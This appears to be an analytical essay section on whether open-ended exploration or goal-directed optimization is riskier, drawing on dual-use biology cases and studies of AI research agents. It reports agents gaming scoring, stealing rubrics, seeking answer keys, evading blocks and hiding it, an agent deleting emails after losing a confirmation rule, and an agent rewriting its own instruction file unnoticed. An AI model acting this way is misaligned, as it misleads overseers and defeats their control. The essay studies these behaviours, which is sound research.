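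Campbell and colleagues find that removing the most toxic compounds from data before publishing it is not a reliable precaution, because a model can learn a trend from mild compounds and extend it to severe ones. They propose keeping the sensitive entries but adding random errors to them, so that a model trained on the data predicts poorly in the dangerous range and well elsewhere. Their tests used artificial data and measurements of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work for toxicity.

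The method also has a drawback, because honest drug designers need accurate toxicity predictions to avoid making poisons by accident. Campbell and colleagues warn that any intervention has to preserve that accuracy. Accurate predictions are even more important for exploratory search than for optimization, because exploratory search covers more unfamiliar chemistry.

### A dangerous result that nobody wanted

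Unlike the toxicity demonstration, which set out to find hazards, the best-known case from human science found one by accident. Two Australian researchers, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, were trying to control mice, a serious pest in Australia. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they hoped to make a contraceptive vaccine by using an altered mousepox virus to turn the immune systems of female mice against their own eggs. One altered virus instead killed the mice, including some whose vaccination should have protected them. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so their 2001 paper raised fears that someone might use a similar change to defeat the smallpox vaccine.

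The researchers did not want to create a lethal virus, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that they had mentioned the possibility in advance. They thought it unlikely because their mice were genetically resistant to mousepox. Two committees reviewed the proposal, and Jackson recalled that neither raised any concern beyond routine containment.

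This case weakens the claim that people can make a goal-directed search safe by inspecting its target. Reducing the number of mice is a harmless target, and the reviewers had a written warning. But the search was for an infectious agent with a strong effect on the immune system, and hazards are probably more common among such agents than in most of biology. The reviewers would have had to ask what else the search might find near its target, as well as whether the target was dangerous.

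We can't infer from one case how often such projects go wrong. Biologists alter the genes of organisms all the time, and the Federation expects some of those experiments to give surprising or dangerous results simply because there are so many. People remember the mousepox study because of its result, but they have mostly forgotten the pest-control projects whose worst outcome was a vaccine that didn't work.

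Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading experts on smallpox, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The Australian government did not object either, since the research had a peaceful purpose and did not break the treaty banning biological weapons. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that the government made this decision largely because it thought another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing how dangerous the result could be.

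That reason for publishing is stronger for goal-directed research than for undirected research. Many groups pursue the same goals, so other researchers will probably encounter a hazard near a popular target, and a warning will help them. If undirected research turns up a poison in a part of chemistry nobody else is studying, there are fewer people to warn, and publishing it would inform potential attackers without preventing many accidents.

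### Collecting unknown viruses and enhancing known ones

Virologists have argued for years about two ways of preparing for the next pandemic, which roughly match the two kinds of search. One is to collect unknown viruses from wild animals and see what is there. The other, called gain-of-function research, is to alter a known virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, to learn what natural evolution might produce. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) write in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that scientists largely ignored the potential for misuse until the dispute over papers on making bird flu more transmissible. The debate then moved from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, towards biosafety, which concerns accidents.

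By the toy model's reasoning, enhancing viruses should produce more hazards per experiment than collecting them from wild animals. Enhancement starts with a dangerous virus and targets a property that would make it more dangerous, so nearly every success is a hazardous finding. Most viruses in wild animals probably can't infect people. A collector also finds only viruses that already exist in nature and would still be there if no one discovered them. Finding one early may give people time to prepare a vaccine.

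This count leaves out some of the risks of collecting. Field workers can catch infections from the live animals they handle, and samples can infect laboratory staff. A catalogue that ranked viruses by threat would be useful to attackers as well as vaccine makers. Collecting is also not closely comparable to the novelty searches that programs run in chemistry, because a chemistry robot makes things that may never have existed.

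In 2026 the American government acted against both practices, though more broadly against enhancement. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, says research whose benefits clearly don't outweigh its risks "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts seven categories of research that the government will no longer fund. They include work that could make pathogens more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, reviving extinct pathogens, and trying to build "mirror life", meaning microbes made from mirror images of natural molecules. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years.

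The policy covers only federally funded work so far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that an interagency group will study how to manage the risks of privately funded research, and that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Defenders of gain-of-function research say it helps scientists predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines in advance. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

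The government has also restricted collection. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, restarted a network for studying emerging diseases in October but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission. The ban applies to one programme, whereas the rules on enhancement apply to all federal funding. This suggests that officials consider enhancement more dangerous, but it is not evidence of the actual risks.

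The new policy is also harder to apply to undirected exploration than to goal-directed research. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on the potential consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). A researcher who plans to make a virus more transmissible can state the intended consequence in one sentence, but one who plans to see what an unfamiliar system does has to guess. The mousepox researchers also had to guess at the side effects of their work and guessed wrong.

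Rules about consequences can also be too broad. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some people who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make matters less clear. 虎嗅网 quotes one of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. If the hazard is that small, stopping the work prevents little harm and may prevent the discovery of a better treatment.

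Research done entirely on computers faces fewer restrictions. *Virologist Opinions* notes that the previous American policy, from May 2024, contained little about it. The new policy doesn't ban funding for AI in biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the field instead. The lighter rules are reasonable as protection against accidents, because a program that only ranks designs can't infect anyone. They are harder to justify when the concern is misuse, since the toxicity demonstration was also done entirely on a computer.

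### Who recognizes a hazard

A search can produce a hazard without anyone realizing it. The most important discovery from the Glasgow robot's experiments was that a few degrees of warmth greatly changed how its droplets moved, but researchers had to spot it in the results. They noticed that the curious algorithm's third run had produced no droplets faster than 5 millimetres per second, although the first two had. They checked the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software before they suspected the temperature of the room, which nobody had been recording. They could notice the effect only because the curious algorithm had produced so many fast droplets, since random search found too few for the change to show.

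The effect was harmless, but a toxic vapour could have gone unnoticed in the same way. The robot recorded the droplets' speed and division, so a mixture that gave off a vapour would have looked ordinary in the data if its droplets moved at an ordinary speed. Grizou and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of measurements could limit what the robot discovers, and hoped that later versions would choose their own measurements from the videos. This might reveal more unexpected behaviour, but a camera would still miss a colourless gas.

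Someone searching for a hazard knows what they have found, or at least what their software predicts. The team that reversed the toxicity score had a list with the worst candidates at the top. An attacker can go straight to those candidates, and a defender can put them on a watch list. An ordinary goal-directed search has no such advantage over exploration. A program that ranks molecules by how strongly they bind to a protein won't flag a poison unless it also measures toxicity.

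Suppose the staff in the toy model recognize each hazardous kind they meet only one time in ten. The novelty-seeker still meets at least one hazardous kind in 96 per cent of runs, but the staff recognize one in only about 15 per cent. In 81 per cent of runs, hazards turn up and nobody recognizes any of them. If a toxicity test raises the recognition rate to nine in ten, that proportion falls to about 4 per cent.

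Staff who don't know they have made a poison can't sell it or publish it as a weapon, but they also won't wear the right gloves and may pour it down the sink. Brackmann and colleagues found that scientists at their conference often had not seen how others could misuse their work, because they were thinking about its benefits. They conclude that a lack of awareness is often more of a problem than a project's intention. This seems right for accidental discoveries, but it is less convincing for the reversed toxicity score, where a person with bad intentions would have been fully aware of the danger.

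Even a visible hazard may attract little attention. Jackson said that four earlier papers on related viruses had reported comparable effects, and the journal that published his study had printed similar work in 1996 and 1998 without controversy. Jackson and Ramshaw did recognize what their own result might mean for smallpox, and consulted smallpox experts before publishing.

Stored specimens can also contain hazards. *Frozen bits of bats could harbor hints about the next spillover virus* (Daniel, 2026) describes scientists' search for dangerous viruses in museum collections of frozen animal tissue. One bat, collected in Angola in 2019, tested positive for a relative of the deadly Hendra and Nipah viruses. The relationship doesn't show that the virus can infect people, but the people who froze the tissue had unknowingly kept a possible threat.

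A curiosity-driven program's archive could contain similar surprises. It might hold thousands of unusual products with exact instructions for making them, most with no known use. Years later, someone could run a toxicity predictor over the archive and rank the products by toxicity, which would turn an undirected search into a directed one. The laboratory can run the same predictor first and withhold what it finds, and it can repeat the check with better predictors as long as it controls the archive. After publication, anyone with a newer predictor can search it.

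## How AI research agents have behaved with and without a set target

Language-model agents can now read papers, write code, run experiments and write up the results, so people can observe their behavior as well as reason about it. Testers have published many reports of agents cheating when they had a score to raise, but few researchers have let agents explore without a set target and recorded what they did.

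### Agents with a score to raise

In 2024, the company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, one of the first systems for automating a whole research project. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, cite it as an early case of agents trying to modify their own launch script, the file that starts them and sets how they run.

The label "open-ended" is a poor guide to whether an agent has a target. Sakana AI described the AI Scientist as a step towards "open-ended" discovery, but Agarwal and colleagues class its successor as mainly goal-driven because it works from a clear research goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is another borderline case. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain that it builds a branching archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system keeps agents based on their scores on two fixed programming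 tests, although the archive resembles open-ended evolution.

The best-known counts of cheating come from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. In June 2025 it reported increasingly clear examples of models trying to cheat to get impossibly high scores on its tasks, some of which came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. According to a blog post from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, METR found that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited details of the scoring instead of doing the work.

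The figures for 2026 are higher. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the scoring in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of software tasks. The model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric. Anthropic found that when the same model was answering hard questions that required searching the web, it sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. When the Chinese developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

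The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR normally estimates the length of the tasks a model can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

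Stealing a rubric is specification gaming, and the direct harm is a misleading test result. Evading a block and hiding the evidence are more worrying, because an agent that does these things in a laboratory could defeat the people supervising it. These cases support part of the argument against goal-directed optimization, because capable agents exploited flawed scores and some resisted attempts to stop them.

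These results are much weaker evidence about whether exploring agents are safer. Testers can count this kind of cheating because each task has a grader and a right answer. An agent with no score has no answer key to steal, so testers would record no cheating of this kind even if it behaved recklessly in other ways. The 80 per cent figure is also not a general rate for research work, because an early version of a test may have more loopholes than a finished one.

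### A program rewarded for surprise

AutoDiscovery, by Agarwal and colleagues, is one of the few research agents with an undirected reward. Its users supply a dataset, such as measurements of freshwater fish or medical records of brain donors, but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the results to propose further hypotheses.

To measure surprise, the program asks the model 30 times whether a hypothesis is true. It then runs the test, shows the model the result and asks 30 more times. Suppose the model answers yes 24 times before the test and 3 times after it. The program starts by treating every probability as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one yes and one no to the count. Its estimate of the model's belief before the test is therefore

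$$\frac{1 + 24}{2 + 30} \approx 78\%,$$

and after the test, when it pools both rounds of answers, the estimate is

$$\frac{1 + 24 + 3}{2 + 60} \approx 45\%.$$

The program counts the result as a surprise because the model's belief has crossed 50 per cent. If the model had answered yes 27 times before the result and 10 times after it, its belief would have fallen from 88 to 61 per cent and the result would have earned no reward. A revision in February 2026 replaced this cut-off with a graded reward, because many hypotheses close to 50 per cent were informative.

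The program chooses which earlier results to build on, dividing its effort between lines of inquiry that have already produced surprises and lines it has barely tried. Agarwal and colleagues ran it for 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, using GPT-4o. It found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search strategies with the same reward, and did best on 17 of the datasets. Its rate of finding surprises hardly fell over the 500 hypotheses. This fits the critics' expectation that a working search for surprise will keep producing things its users did not foresee.

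Agarwal and colleagues also ran the system with only the reward changed. In three alternative versions, they asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with advanced degrees in technical subjects then judged 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
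|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two-thirds of the results that shifted the model's beliefs also surprised people. The other rewards did far worse on this measure, but people found the hypotheses from all the rewards about equally interesting and useful. The choice of reward therefore greatly affected what the search found, even among rewards that set no target outcome. Nobody rated the hypotheses for danger, so the ratings don't show whether any reward led to more dangerous results.

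The reported failures are mundane. The agent can corrupt its own software environment by installing the wrong packages. It occasionally invents variables that aren't in the dataset, despite instructions not to. It can also behave erratically when its working history becomes too long or fills with unexpected output, and work on one hypothesis produced the same warning more than 66,000 times.

The agent that corrupted its software environment while trying to do its work behaved hazardously, though on a very small scale. But the cause was its freedom to install packages, and a goal-directed agent with the same freedom could make the same mistake. The invented variables are more closely connected to the reward for surprise, because a false result is often surprising. Two people checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged that the agent had carried out 98 per cent of them faithfully. Suppose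 that, at this rate, it botches 10 of 500 experiments, and that half of the botched experiments and a tenth of the sound ones give surprising results. The search would then report 5 false surprises and 49 real ones, so about 9 per cent of its surprises would be false even though it botched only 2 per cent of its experiments. A reward for surprise can therefore favour errors, much as a flawed score does in a goal-directed search.

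AutoDiscovery worked only with existing data, so its mistakes could spoil an analysis but could not cause a physical accident such as a fire. The same error rate would be more serious in a program that chose chemical reactions.

### Agents that were free to explore but settled early

Kirgis and colleagues found that their AI research agents explored surprisingly little, which would limit their chances of finding unforeseen dangers that way. They took the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of prediction model have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original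 papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

In trial runs, the agents committed to an approach too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told them not to start writing until they had explored for 48 hours, unless a subagent, a helper that the main agent can call on, judged that they had explored enough. The instruction made little difference. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours and evaluate three methods, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The second agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments. It then wrote a paper arguing that no good method of the kind existed, which one of the original authors called a "huge leap".

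Both agents finished after spending less than half of their model budget, and the reviewers firmly rejected both papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, had much the same faults on the second question, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

The agents' conduct was better than their research. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant gaming of the assessment. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Beforehand, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to cherry-pick or massage their results. There were two lapses. One agent put an access token, which works like a password, into its project's code repository. Subagents also invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case because it had been instructed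 to check their work.

This is very different from an 80 per cent rate of attempted cheating, but it doesn't show that open questions make agents honest. The model was a later version, the work was different, and a paper has no hidden answer key. The agents also had a kind of target, because they knew reviewers would score the paper and they had the reviewers' form. Both agents relied too heavily on the most lenient of their automatic reviewing tools, a mild version of trusting a flawed score.

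In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) got agents to explore further by changing their surroundings. In their system, Station, six agents running three different models choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read. Each agent has to write a proposal and commit to it for a fixed period, and a supervising agent discourages it from switching. The agents must also stop periodically to consider whether a human researcher would find their work important.

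For three of the five tasks, Du and Chung took the research question from a published paper, hid the paper's findings and cut off the agents' internet access. Station's agents recovered 62.7 per cent of the findings on average, compared with 15.4 per cent for a version of OpenAI's Codex that manages a team of agents and between 14.4 and 20.6 per cent for the successor to Sakana's AI Scientist. On one task, removing both the supervision and the pauses for reflection reduced the share of findings Station recovered from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent.

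Even in Station, the agents tended to study what was easy to study, which Du and Chung call the streetlight effect. One task asked how a type of neural network represents time, but many of the agents instead worked on improving the network's memory, which had a clear performance score. Another task was based on a paper, and one of the paper's authors reviewed 24 proposals that went beyond its findings. The reviewer rated three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details.

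In the memory example, nobody had set the agents a score to maximize, but they found one for themselves. Undirected exploration can therefore develop the problems of goal-directed optimization, including gaming the score. The agents' designers may also notice these problems later than usual, because they didn't choose the score.

Station's two remaining tasks had no hidden paper behind them. In one, the agents studied subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of digits. The agents found that the transfer was strongest when training adjusted a moderate number of the second model's parameters, and they found a way to restore the transfer where it had failed. Someone could in principle pass on a dangerous trait in the same way, so this is a mild example of exploration producing knowledge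 with harmful uses. In the other task, the agents found a simple change that made a model less likely to describe things that weren't in an image, which raised its score on 40 questions about images from 28 to 35.

Consulting more models may not make exploration much broader. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to read papers on materials science and biology and propose new hypotheses. Ten hypotheses about materials from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Bisht and colleagues think that training models to give answers people prefer has pushed them towards a consensus.

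Ríos-García and colleagues evaluated more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent. An agent that doesn't revise its beliefs when an experiment contradicts them will not get far in investigating unexpected results.

Exploring agents may have caused few accidents partly because they have rarely reached unfamiliar territory. The droplet robot in Glasgow covered most of the behaviour it could observe because its algorithm kept choosing new targets, but language-model agents given an open question often return to familiar ideas or stop early. Agents with better judgement and more persistence would reach unfamiliar territory more often, so present records seem to understate the risk of undirected exploration.

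### Agents with no task at all

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, went further and told agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who usually only replied to them. Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a note to itself for the next one. Szeider ran six leading models of the time, three times each.

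OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took on projects in all six of their runs. In one, o3 decided to build a knowledge base and began with how ants find routes by leaving scent trails. It then invented an algorithm in which a second scent warns ants away from bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the steps and found four bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three of its runs on philosophical questions about its own nature. A Gemini agent tried to predict what it would do next, got it wrong, and called the result fascinating.

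Without a set task, several of these agents chose a goal in the first cycle and pursued it steadily, unlike a novelty search. Szeider attributes the patterns to training, and models trained to finish tasks may well invent a task when they aren't given one.

None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is weak evidence against the view that any capable agent will soon start to seek survival and resources. If each run had an independent 15 per cent chance of such behaviour, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 18 runs. The agents also had almost no way to gain anything. They could have asked the operator for more tools, but they couldn't have ordered equipment or copied themselves to another computer, and ten cycles left little time for a long plan to work.

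### The OpenClaw incidents

Sheth and colleagues point to several events involving OpenClaw as early signs of what open-ended AI might do. OpenClaw is software that lets a language model act for its user over long periods, for example by managing files and email. In the best-known case, a user told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on a real email inbox. When the agent's memory filled up, the software compressed the earlier part of the conversation and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

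This is a poor example of the danger of undirected exploration, because the agent was neither looking for anything new nor rewarded for novelty. Sheth and colleagues say that it "continued pursuing its task objective" after losing the instruction. The compression removed the safety rule but kept the objective, so the agent did what a goal-directed system does when a constraint disappears.

The fault could affect an exploring agent too, because it lies in how the software manages memory. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar problem in their agents, which also ran on OpenClaw. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run but later forgot and ignored them, so they explored less. A laboratory could reduce the risk for both kinds of agent by enforcing important rules outside the agent's memory, for instance with a lock on the email account that only the user can open.

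A second incident fits the argument about open-endedness better. An OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that guides its behaviour. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Any safety test run before the first night would have tested an agent with different instructions. Some OpenClaw add-ons now let agents change their own settings, prompts and memory without asking the user.

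But this incident, too, involves self-modification rather than a search for novelty. A goal-directed agent has an obvious reason to rewrite its instructions if the new ones help it finish its work, but a novelty-seeking agent might also rewrite them to see what happens. The published description doesn't establish why this agent did it, so the case is evidence that self-modifying agents need repeated testing, whatever their aim.

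The third example is Moltbook, an online community of AI agents. Sheth and colleagues cite a study that found the agents' behaviour drifted over time and adapted to incentives. Goal-directed agents also adapt to incentives, but nobody has to choose the resulting behaviour in advance, so Moltbook falls between research with a set target and research without one.

Sheth and colleagues present the incidents as precursors and acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used. Read that way, the incidents are reasonable warnings about agents that run for a long time and can change themselves, but they are not evidence that rewarding novelty makes an agent more dangerous than setting it a target does.

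### Systematic errors and accidents

Much of the fear of goal-directed AI assumes that a capable agent will make the same kind of mistake consistently, by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far errors follow that pattern. They divided errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence.

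Suppose a program should heat a reaction to 80 degrees. If it always heats the reaction to 90, it behaves as if it had the wrong goal, and its average squared error is 100, all of it bias. If it instead reaches 70 degrees half the time and 90 the other half, it can't reliably pursue any goal. Its average squared error is still 100, but the average temperature is right, so all of the error is variance.

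Hägele and colleagues gave several 2025 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Long attempts at a question were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although average accuracy was similar, so the pattern was not only due to hard problems taking longer.

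Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as incoherent as smaller models or more so, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

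Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, the most frightening risk from goal-directed agents, that one carries out a long, coherent plan to gain power, is less likely. Accidents can still kill people, though, and both kinds of agent would have them. Averaging the results of four independent attempts cuts the variance to a quarter, but a laboratory can't average away physical damage such as an overheated reactor.

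This result doesn't conflict with METR's findings about cheating. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where the score matched what people wanted, so models had little to exploit. Rubric-stealing reflects bias from a badly specified objective, and they expect this kind of bias to come to dominate as models become more capable and other errors shrink.

Their measure can also make deliberate misconduct look like an accident. Record a 1 for each run in which an agent cheats and a 0 for each run in which it doesn't, and set 0 as the target. If the agent cheats with probability $p$, the average squared error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$, and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The error-incoherence is therefore

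$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1 - p.$$

An agent that cheats in 80 per cent of runs has an error-incoherence of 20 per cent, so its misconduct counts as mostly systematic. An agent that cheats in 2 per cent of runs has an error-incoherence of 98 per cent, even if it plans each cheat carefully. A high figure means that the agent's behaviour varies between runs, but its harmful actions may still be purposeful.

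The measure is harder to apply to undirected exploration, because bias can only be measured against a target. Hägele and colleagues could still measure how much a model's free-form answers to safety questions varied, and they found that the variation grew with the length of reasoning. But an exploring agent is often meant to produce varied results, so a more useful test would check whether it kept to its safety limits while producing them.

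### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares the harm done by goal-directed and exploring agents while keeping the model, the tools and the budget the same. METR's figures come from software tasks with graders. Szeider's agents could only take notes and send messages, and AutoDiscovery analysed old datasets. If one group behaved worse than another, the cause could be the objective, the model or the opportunities its set-up gave it.

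Agarwal and colleagues came closest by changing only AutoDiscovery's reward, but they measured how surprising, interesting and useful the results were. *MISR* also includes a directed and an undirected test. In the directed test, an agent gets a list of questions and searches a computer for the answers. In the undirected test, it explores the computer freely and gets the questions afterwards. Fronsdal and Lindner scored how much the agents learned, but researchers could use the same design to count how often agents deleted files, changed settings or opened things they had no permission to open.

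Such an experiment should count only harms that both kinds of agent could cause. Either kind could exceed a temperature limit, damage its equipment or misreport a result, but an agent can steal an answer key only if one exists. The experiment would also need many runs. If one kind of agent misbehaved in 2 per cent of runs and the other in 4 per cent, researchers would need about 1,100 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Kirgis and colleagues' two main agents each used at least $1,000 of their model budget, so 2,200 such runs would cost more than $2 million. Short tasks would be much cheaper, but they would reveal less about problems that appear only after days of work, such as forgotten instructions.

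Researchers would also have to measure how widely the exploring agents searched. Otherwise an agent that settled on its first idea after five hours would count as evidence that exploration is safe.
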